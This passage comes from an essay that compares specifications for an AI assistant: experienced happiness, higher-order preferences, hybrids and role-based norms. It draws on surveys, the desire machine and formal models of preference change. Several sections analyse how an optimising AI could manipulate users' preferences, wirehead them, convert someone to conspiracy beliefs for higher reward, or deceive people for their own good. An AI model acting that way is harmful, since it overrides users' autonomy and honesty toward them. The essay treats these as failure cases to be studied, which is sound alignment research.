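| A sociable college or a highly selective one | 22% | 3% |
| More sleep or more income | 23% | 1% |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 35% | 3% |

The fruit choice was a check on the method, because nothing but enjoyment should matter much when choosing a free snack. The two answers nearly always matched for the fruit. They differed most often in the kinds of decisions that students had named as important in their lives.

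The scenario about fame resembles the sculptor's, and its result is a reason not to romanticise sacrifice. Among the students who chose against their expected happiness, more chose the easier life than the fame. When people give up happiness for something else, it is often for a salary. In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, people favoured that option more when choosing than when predicting which would make them happier.

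To find out what else mattered, Benjamin and colleagues asked the students to compare the options on eleven other aspects of life. The students' own happiness was by far the best predictor of choice. A one-point rise in happiness on a seven-point scale was associated with a 0.46-point rise on the six-point scale of choice. The corresponding rise was 0.12 points for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and family happiness, and 0.06 for social status. Happiness alone explained 38 percent of the variation in choices, and adding the other eleven aspects raised this only to 41 percent. The other aspects added more in the scenario about a passion or a practical career, where they raised it from 24 to 37 percent.

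Some respondents also said which option they would want themselves to choose, which is close to stating a second-order volition. In 28 percent of cases, this differed from what they thought they would choose, so temptation or weak will may explain some of the mismatches. But when the researchers used these answers in place of the choices, other aspects of life still mattered alongside happiness, so respondents didn't want themselves to maximise happiness alone.

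These results have several limits. The choices were hypothetical, and someone who chose the better-paid job might hesitate if she actually faced the night shifts. The questions asked people to predict their happiness or life satisfaction in general, not their total instant utility, so they could be wrong about which option would feel better. Asking the same people for both a choice and a prediction may also have encouraged them to make the two differ. The average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting it to make them happier was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions, and 7.4 when different people answered each.

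On the other hand, the surveys may understate how many people would trade happiness for something else. Some of the Denver patients compared fame with three different incomes. About 12 percent gave mismatched answers at any one income, but among those whose answers moved consistently with the income, 22 percent gave a mismatched answer for at least one of the three.

A hedonist can say the mismatches are mistakes. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues argue that people who are trying to be rational give too little weight to how things will feel and too much to things they can count, such as pay. Only 7 percent of the students said any mismatch in their answers was a mistake, but 23 percent thought they would regret it. Neither figure shows whether the mismatches were mistakes, since people don't always notice their mistakes and can regret sensible choices.

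Real decisions give similar results. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* describes a 2014 study in which the same team surveyed students from 23 medical schools who had just ranked the hospital training programmes they hoped to join. Their rankings matched what they expected to make them happiest, or most satisfied with life, about 70 to 80 percent of the time. When the two differed, some students had preferred a prestigious programme or the city where their spouse wanted to live. Students prepare for this decision for years with their schools' help, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the roughly one quarter of answers that didn't match.

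Kahneman moved away from the idea that people want to maximise happiness. In a 2018 interview quoted in UCLA Anderson Review, he said he had left happiness research because people actually want to be satisfied with themselves and with their lives. The Denver data loosely fit this view, since choices differed from expected life satisfaction in 11 percent of cases and from two measures of expected happiness in 17 percent.

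*What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) found that people most valued improvements in their family's wellbeing, their financial security and their health. It suggests that theories of wellbeing may overemphasise happiness and life satisfaction. People's priorities varied widely within demographic groups but not between them, so an assistant couldn't guess a woman's priorities from her age or income and would have to learn them from her.

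Her answers might partly reflect what she is used to. *Better the devil you know* reports a survey of 4,000 British and American people who chose between being happy and being physically healthy. People were more likely to choose an unhappy life if they were unhappy themselves, and an unhealthy life if they were unhealthy. An unhappy man who tells his assistant that happiness isn't important to him may have thought about it carefully, or he may have stopped expecting to be happy.

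### Which cases count against which specification

The strongest cases against serving experience alone are those in which someone knows how bad a feeling is and still endorses it. The widow is a stronger example than the sculptor because no treatment could give her what she wants without the grief, whereas a better treatment could let him do his work without the misery. The surveys show that a designer who chose experienced utility would overrule ordinary people, such as a doctor who takes a less enjoyable post to be near her husband's family. They can't establish that such people are right about their own good.

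Always prioritizing higher-order preferences fails in a different case, when a person judges her own desires badly. Emily's judgement was poorly informed, and an assistant could have helped by pointing out when she was happy and when she wasn't. The man who is ashamed of his attraction may also be relying on a false belief, for example that it will make him ill, and correcting that belief might be enough. But he may know all the facts and still want to be rid of the attraction. A specification that always prioritizes the higher-order preference then gives the AI no reason to refuse to help him remove it, and one that only weighs preferences by strength gives the AI a reason only if the attraction is strong enough.

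The patient's case is mainly evidence against inferring what people want from choices they base on memory. The case of the woman with the phone is also evidence against relying on choices. It is evidence against experienced utility only if the videos raise her experienced utility overall, and for many people who scroll past midnight, they probably don't.

A designer who wants the assistant to help the woman but not the man needs a standard that doesn't depend on the order of a preference, such as whether the desire does damage or how it fits with the rest of the person's life. Both standards are disputable, and an assistant could misapply either. Some mistakes would also be harder to undo than others. If the assistant locks the woman's phone and has misjudged her, she can unlock it in the morning, but if the assistant removes the man's attraction, he might no longer want it back.

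## When the AI can change what people want

A specification based on higher-order preferences seems to rule out wireheading, but only if people's preferences stay the same while the AI tries to satisfy them.

An AI can satisfy a preference by changing either the world or the preference so that the two match. Suppose an assistant scores well when the desires of the woman with the phone agree with her wishes about them. The assistant could help her lose the desire for videos, which is what she would ask for. It could also tell her every evening that she is too hard on herself, until she stops minding the habit. Either would end the conflict, and reassuring her is probably easier.

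She might also have a third-order preference to go on minding, but the assistant could weaken that too. Adding more orders of preference doesn't help, because an AI that can change a preference at one level can probably change the one above it.

### The desire machine

In *The Desire Machine*, Forrester (2024) imagines a device that does this to all of a person's desires at once. Minor neurosurgery makes her desire whatever happens. She goes back to the real world and nothing frustrates her any more, but she also has no reason to change anything, so she sinks into lethargy.

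Desire-satisfaction theory could object to the experience machine because nobody reads the novel that its user thinks she has published. But a user of the desire machine really does get everything she wants, so desire-satisfaction theory recommends entering it. Hedonism does too, because she feels good. Forrester thinks both theories are clearly wrong to recommend it, even if we consider only her own good and not her family's.

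The theory has this result because it must use some set of desires to evaluate a change of desires. If it uses the ones a person has before the change, almost any change looks like a mistake. Someone who stops wanting a thing also stops trying to get it, so her old desire is less likely to be fulfilled. By that standard, a child who dreams of being an astronaut should never give up the dream. Forrester probably overstates this, because a smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes already has a desire that favours losing the craving, though few young children have a similar desire to outgrow their ambitions.

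If the theory uses the desires she has afterwards, the desires that are easiest to satisfy look best. Someone who could acquire either a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking should choose woodworking, because she is more likely to fulfill that desire. By the same reasoning, a desire that is already fulfilled is better still, and the machine provides only desires of that kind.

One possible remedy is to require coherence, so that a change of desires is rational if it makes them fit together better. For example, people should want the means to their ends, and shouldn't want something while also wanting not to want it. The machine's user might end up with coherent desires, but they wouldn't be a coherent extension of the ones she had before.

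*The Desire Machine* raises three objections to this remedy. First, observation can correct a coherent set of beliefs, but it is unclear what could correct a coherent set of desires. The philosopher Dale Dorsey proposes using people's judgements of lives they have lived, but the machine's user would judge her life to be excellent. Second, coherence doesn't separate good changes in desire from bad ones. An adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of those he had at five, and Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires. Third, coherence might show that the user shouldn't enter the machine, but not that she would be worse off inside, where more of her desires are fulfilled.

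The last objection is a bigger problem for a theory of wellbeing than for an engineer, who could forbid the AI to make incoherent changes. The other two are problems for both, since an AI that enforced coherence could still make a cruel man crueler.

Forrester prefers a different remedy, based on whether a desire fits its object. Fear is fitting when its object is dangerous, and he argues that a desire is fitting when its object is worth wanting. The more fitting a fulfilled desire is, the more it adds to wellbeing. Suppose a woman has 10 fulfilled desires outside the machine, with an average fit of 0.8, for a total of 8. Inside, she wants every injustice that occurs and wants nothing to improve. She has 100 fulfilled desires there, but their average fit is 0.05, for a total of 5, so she should not enter. If the average fit inside were 0.1, her total there would be 10 and she should enter,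 so the remedy works only if the desires she has inside fit very badly.

This remedy gives up the idea that a person's wellbeing depends only on what she actually wants. What is worth wanting can still vary between individuals, as dog food is worth wanting for a dog but not for its owner. But an AI designer who adopted the remedy would have to decide which desires are fitting, and one appeal of a preference-based specification was that it spared designers that decision. The designer could also be wrong, as were the people who taught the man to be ashamed of his attraction and thought they knew which desires were fitting.

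A desire theorist who wants to avoid that implication could deny that gaining a new desire and having it fulfilled makes a person better off. The machine would then do its user no good, and would take away things she already wanted. But a teacher who gave a bored pupil a love of music would also have done him no good, unless the music served some desire he already had.

### One woman, three verdicts

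The mother who would be horrified to lose interest in her children rejects wireheading now. Once she was wired, she would want the electrical current, want to want it, and approve of wanting to want it. Suppose an AI plans over two steps. First it either operates on her or leaves her alone, and then she lives with the result.

The scores below are invented and already include her preferences of every order. By her present preferences, each step without wireheading scores 4, and each step in which the AI operates on her or she lives wired scores −10. By the preferences she would have once wired, each of those operation or wired steps scores 20.

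| Preferences used | Leave her alone | Wire her | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those she has now | 4 + 4 = 8 | −10 − 10 = −20 | Leave her alone |
| Those she has at each step | 4 + 4 = 8 | −10 + 20 = 10 | Wire her |
| Those she has at the end | 4 + 4 = 8 | 20 + 20 = 40 | Wire her |

Her life under each option is the same in every row, and only the time of evaluation differs. Asking her can't settle which row is right, because her answer depends on when the AI asks.

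The middle row also depends on how far ahead the AI plans. If a wired step scored 15 instead of 20, wiring her would total 5 over two steps, while leaving her alone would still total 8. Over three steps, wiring her would total 20, while leaving her alone would total 12. So her objection would protect her only from an AI that plans no further than two steps.

A hedonist doesn't have to choose a time of evaluation, because each moment counts once, by how it felt, and changing how someone later judges it makes no difference. This is an advantage over a specification based on preferences, but hedonism still implies that the AI should wire the mother. Suppose her instant utility is 3 in ordinary life and 9 when wired, and the operation is painless and leaves the first step at 3. Over the two steps, leaving her alone totals 6 and wiring her totals 12.

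### Models in which preferences change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the problem formally. Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) that scores the step from state s to state s′ by action a. The AI looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns the highest expected total reward.

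In the new model, the person has a cognitive state θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her evaluations. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ, and an action can change both the world and the person:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

Different versions of one person can therefore score the same step differently. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

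In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. At first he scores each step without them at 10 and a step with them at −100. As a believer, he scores a step with them at 100 and a step without them at −100. If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at each moment, leaving him alone scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but converting him scores higher over three (100 to 30).

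Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two sets of preferences, where the AI can cause an irreversible switch from one to the other. If the AI can reach a higher average reward per step after the switch than the best average without it, an AI that scores each moment by the preferences of that moment will cause the switch, provided it plans far enough ahead. The mother's case meets these conditions if the operation is permanent. Her horror counts only until the switch, and the higher reward afterward will eventually outweigh any finite amount of it.

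A defender of scoring by each moment's preferences could argue that Bob's −100 should be more negative, because he is objecting to many years as a believer. But if Bob may lower his score to prevent the change, the believer may raise his to secure it, and neither has a reason to stop. Adding the scores also assumes that a point means the same to both versions of Bob, much as adding Ann's and Ben's feelings assumes that they share a scale.

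The paper compares eight objectives. The table shows what each recommends for Bob, over at least three steps, and for Derek. Derek longs to be a poet, but he will hate poetry if the AI pushes him into it.

| Objective | Preferences used to score each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at that step | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | Those he has at the end | Convert him | Push him into poetry |
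| Initial reward | Those he has at the start | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had by then without the AI | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at that step, but the AI may not affect how they develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | Those he has at that step, with no planning beyond it | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
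| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have, and each must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Derek's case shows that an AI serving someone's initial preferences can still change them. He wants to be a poet, so the AI makes him one, and he then scores every step at −10. Such an AI can also trap people in their initial preferences. If Bob had started as a believer, it would keep him one, and would convert him again if he ever lost interest.

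Short-sighted planning would prevent some slow manipulation, but it isn't safe either. An AI that plans only one step ahead will give a reader clickbait, because it doesn't take into account that she will trust its recommendations less tomorrow.

The two objectives that leave both men alone do so because they are very cautious. ParetoUD allows influence only if no version of the person would have preferred the AI to do nothing. Doing nothing always passes that test, and it may be the only policy that passes when a person's possible selves disagree strongly. Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective they tried either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

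They also argue that no general formula can tell good influence from bad using only the structure of the preferences. Diana is lying on the sofa scrolling through bad news, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has energy, she wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired. Her scores are identical to Bob's. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a formula that uses only the scores must give the same answer for both.

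Higher-order preferences could supply some of the missing information. Diana may wish, even on the sofa, that she wanted to exercise, while Bob presumably doesn't wish that he believed in conspiracies. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly score a move from one set of preferences to another, and they suggest adding this ability, which would help distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. But the designer would still have to choose between Bob's higher-order preferences before and after his conversion, since he may be glad of it afterward.

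These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often. They also assume that the AI knows every reward function a person could have and how each action would change her. In practice it would have to learn both, and a person who gives different answers in January and March may have changed her mind or just be inconsistent. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) criticises methods that learn from a single snapshot of people's preferences, and notes that data collected over time can reveal whether and how those preferences change. According to *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), how far AI agents reshape preferences is still poorly understood.

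### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026) build on this model in *Constructive Alignment*, but they don't treat influence as something to avoid. They argue that an AI will inevitably shape what people want if they use it for long enough, so designers should decide how it may do so.

They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Higher-order preferences belong mostly to the identity layer, along with long-term plans and commitments. Values such as security and benevolence form a separate, more abstract layer.

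The AI tries to improve an estimate of the person's wellbeing, which includes both the satisfaction of her preferences and objective aspects of flourishing. Kanwal and Tran add five requirements:

- Inner coherence limits how much the layers conflict over time.
- Reflective endorsement limits how much the person, judging by her preferences at the end of the period, would wish that things had gone differently.
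- Bounded influence limits how far the AI moves her preferences from where they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention.
- Epistemic integrity forbids the AI to increase her factual errors about matters that shape her preferences.
- Empowerment tells the AI to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

The wired mother passes most of these. She wants the current at every level, so her layers agree. She endorses the operation in retrospect because the test uses her final preferences. She needn't believe anything false about what the AI did. Empowerment might protect her if the current left her unable to do anything else, but it applies only when the AI is unsure about her preferences, and hers may be very clear once she is wired.

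Bounded influence can rule out wiring her. Suppose her preferences are at 0 now, would stay there without the AI, and would move to 1 if it wired her. If the AI may never move them more than 0.1 from the baseline, which is where they would be without it, it can't wire her. Kanwal and Tran describe this as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula measures the distance from the baseline at each moment, so wiring her slowly would also break the limit.

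The same limit would stop an AI from treating an addict whose preferences had to move by 0.5. A further limit, on the sum of the daily shifts, penalises changes that last. A lasting shift of 0.05 uses 0.05 of the allowance every day, so an allowance of 10 runs out after 200 days, even if the person has only come to like vegetables. The result also depends on the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran say might, in education, be the influence of a human tutor. If the baseline were a clinic that would have wired the mother anyway, the AI could wire her without counting as an influence.

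The AI might also leave her alone because losing interest in her children would make her life worse by some objective measure. But the designer would then be relying on a view about what is good for people, as Forrester does in appealing to fitting desires.

Kanwal and Tran call their requirements meta-preferences, but designers set the limits, and no requirement refers directly to what the mother wants beforehand. Her refusal matters only if it affects the AI's estimate of her wellbeing. They mention an alternative, requiring endorsement throughout a period, which would protect her if the period included the day before the operation. They present the framework as a starting point and leave the measures, limits and baseline open. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's preferences are already heading towards addiction or violence.

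### The mistake of freezing preferences

A designer could protect the mother completely by freezing her present preferences and serving them for the rest of her life. But this would prevent many changes that most people think are good.

In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's preferences while he still approves of his unhealthy ways of thinking. If it keeps serving those preferences, it will encourage the same thoughts for years, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Similarly, a tutor that served only what a bored schoolboy currently wants would never teach him to enjoy reading.

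Freezing people's present preferences is less harmful if those include higher-order preferences. An AI that served them would still help Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wants to stop wanting the drug, to recover, though it wouldn't help the willing addict do so. It also wouldn't help a man who is comfortable despising his neighbours to change, because people seldom ask for moral lessons they don't know they need.

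Updating the preferences every year would let people grow, but it would bring back the original problem. The AI could change Bob's preferences in March and record the new ones in December, and he would sincerely confirm them. An AI can also change preferences without trying to. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preference was weak. So an assistant that only offers choices may still shape what its user likes.

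### Telling good changes from bad ones

Requiring consent in advance is an obvious way to distinguish helping someone change from manipulating her. It would rule out wiring the mother but allow treating the unwilling addict. In the survey in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 percent of respondents opposed AI that argues for a position and tries to influence its users, partly because they wanted to make their own decisions. They might still accept influence they had asked for.

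A person's consent to having an AI refuse their requests can conflict with their later wishes. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

An AI might also obtain consent in stages. The mother would refuse the full operation today, but she might accept a slight lift in her mood. In her better mood she might accept a stronger one, and each version of her could agree to the next until she was fully wired. Requiring her to approve the final result before the first step would prevent this, but it would also rule out changes nobody can describe in advance, such as how ten years of studying philosophy will change what a person cares about.

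A ban on deception would stop Alice's assistant from falsely telling her that her diet is harmless. But it wouldn't stop the assistant from changing what she wants through surgery, drugs or a careful selection of true facts. If an assistant told the woman with the phone only about happy people who enjoy videos, she might stop wanting to quit without hearing anything false.

Requiring changes to be reversible would not by itself give the wired mother a way out, because she would never ask to have the current switched off. The AI could switch it off once a year, restore her old preferences and ask whether she wanted to continue. She would presumably say no. But her wired self would object to the interruption, and nothing in the test justifies letting her unwired self decide. The requirement would also rule out some good changes, because a man who has come to care about animals after visiting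 a slaughterhouse can't forget what he saw.

Another approach is to look at how the change happened. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies disempowerment in real conversations with AI models, doesn't count a change as distortion if it comes from genuine moral learning. For that, the user must reflect on the AI's view, integrate it thoughtfully and feel that the result authentically represents their own values. The operation on the mother would fail this test because it bypasses her reflection, but so would a medicine that removed a craving and many ordinary ways of acquiring a taste. The feeling of authenticity is also weak evidence, because the person reports it after the change.

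A stricter rule would require the person to approve of the change both before and after. This blocks wiring the mother and converting Bob, and it allows treatment for an addict who wants it and is later glad of it. It still blocks moral growth in anyone who doesn't want it.

The rule also fails to protect the man who is ashamed of his attraction. After years of thought, he asks the AI to remove it. The AI doesn't lie to him, it offers to reverse the procedure, and he is glad afterwards. The change passes all of these tests. Anyone who thinks the AI should have refused has to say either that the attraction was worth keeping or that his upbringing had already changed his preferences in a way that should disqualify them.

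## Specifications that combine the two or replace both

Experienced utility and higher-order preferences are each wrong in some cases, so a designer might tell the AI to pursue both and hope that each covers the other's failures. Whether this prevents wireheading depends on how she combines them and how much weight she gives each.

### Two targets and one budget

Suppose an AI spends a share s of its resources on producing pleasure directly in people's brains and the rest on giving people what they want. This yields 100 × s units of happiness and 10 × (1 − s) units of preference fulfilment, so the same resources can produce ten times as many units of happiness as of fulfilment.

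The simplest combination is a weighted sum. With a weight of w on happiness and 1 − w on fulfilment, the AI maximises

100ws + 10(1 − w)(1 − s).

Raising s from 0 to 1 adds 100w and takes away 10(1 − w). The AI therefore puts everything into pleasure when w is greater than 1/11, and nothing into it when w is smaller. Even if the designer gave preferences 90 percent of the weight (w = 0.1), the AI would still wirehead everybody.

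If she adds the logarithms of the two quantities instead, the AI maximises

w log(100s) + (1 − w) log(10(1 − s)).

This is highest when w/s = (1 − w)/(1 − s), so s = w. With 90 percent of the weight on preferences, the AI now spends 10 percent of its resources on pleasure. The 100 does not appear in this result, so the share would stay the same even if the same resources produced a thousand times as much pleasure.

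The table compares four rules. The first two use a weight of 1/4 on happiness.

| What the AI maximises | Share spent on pleasure | Happiness | Preference fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weighted sum | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| The weighted sum of logarithms | 25% | 25 | 7.5 |
| Whichever quantity is lower | 9.1% | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Happiness, with fulfilment kept at 9 or more | 10% | 10 | 9 |

Each rule contains a judgement about how much happiness people should give up for fulfilment, and the reverse. Under the sum, a unit of happiness is worth the same amount of fulfilment however little fulfilment is left. Under the logarithms, going from 1 to 2 is worth as much as going from 50 to 100, and losing the last bit of either quantity is infinitely bad. The logarithms also need a meaningful zero. A neutral feeling may provide one for happiness, although someone in constant pain would fall below it,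 where the logarithm is undefined. Preference fulfilment has no obvious zero, and the choice of zero changes what the AI does. If the designer added 5 points of fulfilment to every outcome, the AI in the second row would spend 37.5 percent on pleasure instead of 25 percent.

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports the sum only if the measures being added are utilities, which already include an attitude to risk. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains the theorem for an AI that serves many people. If the people and the AI all follow the standard axioms of expected utility, and the AI prefers one option to another whenever everybody does, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. The same mathematics applies to two measures of one person's good. A designer who thinks that a guaranteed happiness of 10 is as good as an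 even chance of 1 or 100 is already using the logarithm of happiness as her utility, and the theorem doesn't settle whether she should.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) recommends keeping different values separate, because designers can't recover them after compressing them into a single reward. A plain sum gives 10 both to an outcome with 5 each of happiness and fulfilment and to one with 10 of happiness and no fulfilment. Separate numbers would preserve the difference, but the AI would still have to choose. In the example, increasing the share s always gives more happiness and less fulfilment, so no share is better than another on both.

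If the designer let each person choose the rule, happiness would count only as much as that person wanted it to, as in Armstrong's weighted synthesis, and the specification would again be based on preferences alone.

### Authentic happiness

The philosopher L. W. Sumner combined the two targets differently in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). He argued that a person's life goes well to the extent that she is authentically happy. He defined happiness as satisfaction with her life, in both feeling and judgement, rather than a total of pleasant moments. Her happiness is authentic if it is informed and autonomous. Roughly, this means that learning more about her circumstances wouldn't undermine it, and that she judges her life by her own values rather than ones instilled by indoctrination.

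The information condition doesn't protect the wired mother, because she would still be delighted if someone told her everything about the operation. The autonomy condition does, because the AI replaced the values by which she used to judge her life. If she had thought about wireheading for years and then asked for it, her happiness afterwards might well be authentic.

In the experience machine case, the information condition matters more. Someone who believes her simulated friends are real, and would be devastated to learn the truth, isn't authentically happy. But someone who knows they are simulated and doesn't mind could be, so authentic happiness requires contact with reality only for people who care about it.

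This view could also explain what was wrong with removing the ashamed man's attraction. If his upbringing amounted to indoctrination, his relief afterwards isn't autonomous, even if it is sincere. But everyone's values come partly from their upbringing, so a designer would need a standard that separates teaching from indoctrination. The man's parents would probably reject the designer's standard, and she would no longer be neutral between their way of life and others.

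Authentic happiness is also harder to measure than happiness. The woman with the phone can say in a survey how satisfied she is with her life, but the AI also has to predict what she would say if she knew things she doesn't. It could find out by telling her, but that might destroy her happiness.

A designer must also decide whether inauthentic happiness counts for nothing or just for less. If the mother's happiness is again 3 in ordinary life and 9 when wired, and the AI halves the value of inauthentic happiness, the wired life still scores 4.5, more than the ordinary one. The AI would have to discount inauthentic happiness by more than two-thirds to leave her unwired.

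### An election inside the brain

In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Tomasik looks for a compromise between the two views in how the brain makes decisions. He compares a decision to an election among the brain's parts. Late at night, some parts vote for sleep and others for staying up to answer a comment. If staying up wins by 55 percent to 45, the person only weakly prefers it. Pulling a hand out of scalding water wins by a landslide with very high turnout, so that preference matters much more.

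A creature's behaviour sometimes conflicts with what it feels. Tomasik imagines a mind in which the signal from the emotional centre is reversed before it reaches the part that controls motivation, so that the creature seeks out what makes it suffer. An AI that relied on the creature's behaviour would help it suffer. Tomasik would rely mainly on what the emotional centre registered. His hybrid gives the brain's hedonic systems, which produce pleasure and suffering, more weight than the systems that override them.

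An electrode that produced wanting without liking would therefore get little support. Tomasik expects that people who want something they don't like usually also "meta-want" not to want it, as many drug addicts do. For an implant that produced real pleasure, the result would depend on how the votes were weighted. Suppose the mother's hedonic systems cast 30 votes for the operation, and the rest of her brain casts 10 for it and 60 against. If all votes count equally, the operation loses by 60 to 40. If hedonic votes count double, it wins by 70 to 60.

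The experience machine raises the same difficulty, since her hedonic systems would presumably respond to a good enough simulation of a friend as they do to a real one. Tomasik allows other systems to prevail if they are genuine members of the electorate rather than "voter fraud", but he gives no test for telling the two apart. He is also inclined to think that preferences about the outside world matter in themselves. Reading a friend's private diary goes against the friend's wishes even if she never finds out. A version of the hybrid that gave such preferences enough weight would reject the machine for anyone who wanted a real life.

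Tomasik calls the main danger neural authoritarianism. Suppose most of a man's neurons would accept a kick in the knee for a trip to an amusement park, but the man refuses. Tomasik's intuition is against forcing him. If the man wanted the trade and his neurons opposed it, Tomasik would be more inclined to stop him. Tomasik also warns that outsiders may judge a person's feelings less accurately than that person does, and that the power to overrule people invites abuse. He leans towards idealised preferences rather than the hybrid.

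The hybrid is also very hard to apply. Mood reports and choices are both indirect evidence of the votes, and a designer would have to decide which parts of the brain are voters before she could check whether an AI had counted the votes correctly.

### Raising happiness within limits

A designer could also use higher-order preferences as a side constraint. The AI would maximize a person's experienced utility, but only through options that didn't conflict with her current higher-order preferences. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, also use side constraints, though for a different set of goals. Their AI declines a request if every way of helping would violate a constraint.

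For the woman with the phone, the AI would look for the most pleasant evening that didn't feed her desire for videos. It might suggest a funny audiobook that switches off after twenty minutes. This would serve her wish better than more videos and leave her in a better mood than a locked phone would.

The mother's horror at losing interest in her children rules out wireheading her, however much pleasure it would bring. Someone who wants to be wired and endorses that desire has no such protection, so the AI would wire him if nothing else felt better. Babies have no higher-order preferences, so the designer would need a separate rule to stop the AI from wiring them.

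The limit gives less protection against the experience machine. Inside the machine, the mother would still love her children, so she would have the desires she wants to have. She objects because she wants to raise her real children, which is a first-order desire. The designer could extend the limit to first-order desires, but if all of them counted, the AI could never close the video app, because the woman wants to keep watching.

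A better version would count only the first-order desires that a person endorses. This would include the mother's desire to raise her real children and exclude the woman's desire for the next video. But people endorse more desires than they can satisfy in one evening. If the woman wants to phone her mother, see a friend and go to bed early, every option might frustrate a desire she endorses, leaving the AI with nothing to suggest.

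A limit also ignores how strong a preference is unless the designer sets a threshold. A man's faint wish that he didn't love romantic comedies would stop the AI from recommending one. The ashamed man's wish would stop it from introducing him to potential partners, even if a relationship would make him happy. The AI wouldn't have to remove his attraction, but it could if that were the most pleasant option left.

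The limit also leaves a gap for comforting falsehoods. Kazeev and Phan point out that people's inflated views of their own abilities help keep them motivated and well. An AI that aimed only at good outcomes would discover this and learn to deceive people for their own good. It might exaggerate how well a treatment works so that a patient keeps taking it. The limit allows this unless the patient has a higher-order preference against being comforted this way. Kazeev and Phan would make honesty a constraint for everyone, which closes the gap but overrides the preference of a patient who sincerely wants to be flattered.

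### Norms for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give up both targets. They argue that a preference shows only that someone ranks one option above another, not why. People construct preferences from their values and reasons, so an AI should treat preferences as evidence of what matters to them rather than as its target.

They model a decision in three stages called evaluate, commensurate and decide. The woman with the phone might first evaluate the next video separately as amusing, as a way to unwind and as something that will leave her tired. She then commensurates these evaluations by combining them into one ranking for the occasion, and decides by acting on that ranking. She may combine them differently at midnight than at breakfast.

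Sometimes a person can't combine competing values into a single score. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without considering them equally good. A utility function can't represent this, because it assigns each option a number and so must rank one higher or treat them as equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against price.

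The three stages describe how people decide, not what an AI should do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI follow norms that fit its role. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. They suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what a person wants, or pretend to know the answer when her options are hard to compare. It respects her values, which can take priority over her immediate requests, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people and may refuse to harm them.

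At midnight, such an assistant might remind the woman of what she said at breakfast, mention how tired she was after her last late night, and leave the decision to her. It wouldn't secretly choose duller videos. The video app has a different role, and the norms for entertainers might allow it to keep playing videos. The mother's assistant would respect her refusal of the implant. An assistant would help someone considering the experience machine to understand it, but wouldn't push them in either direction.

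Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that developers already do something like this. Annotators who judge which of two responses is more helpful or truthful are applying a standard, not necessarily reporting which one they would enjoy.

The proposal is less clear about what happens when the norms conflict. The assistant should perhaps stop the videos if the woman's values take priority over her request, but it should stay neutral if her choice is a hard one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they can't give a definitive list of criteria and society will have to decide collectively. They want the people affected to negotiate the norms, or the AI to follow norms that those people would agree to.

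Kazeev and Phan object that a negotiation among people with bad values may endorse those values. If the ashamed man's community set the norms, his assistant might have to help him remove his attraction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly answer this by favouring standards that nobody could reasonably reject, since other gay men in the community could reasonably reject a standard that required such help. But somebody then has to judge whose objections are reasonable, and the man's parents will disagree with the designer about that too.

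Kazeev and Phan's own proposal is a fixed set of goals for the AI, which should be competent, and accurate, honest and lawful in how it helps. This doesn't settle what to do for the woman with the phone either. They measure competence by results and choose which results to measure according to the user's goal, but her goal is what is in dispute.

*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) distinguishes values, moral judgements and socially enforced norms, and finds that researchers often don't specify which of these a system should follow. The distinction matters for an assistant because the woman may value rest even though nobody around her thinks it is wrong to stay up.

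A designer who follows role-based norms also gives up the single number that makes an optimiser easy to train and test. Evaluators have to judge whether the assistant behaved well, and they may disagree. The norms aren't completely neutral. Leaving the decision to the user suits people who want to run their own lives, but a woman who wants the phone taken out of her hand might find such an assistant useless.

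### Thick models of value

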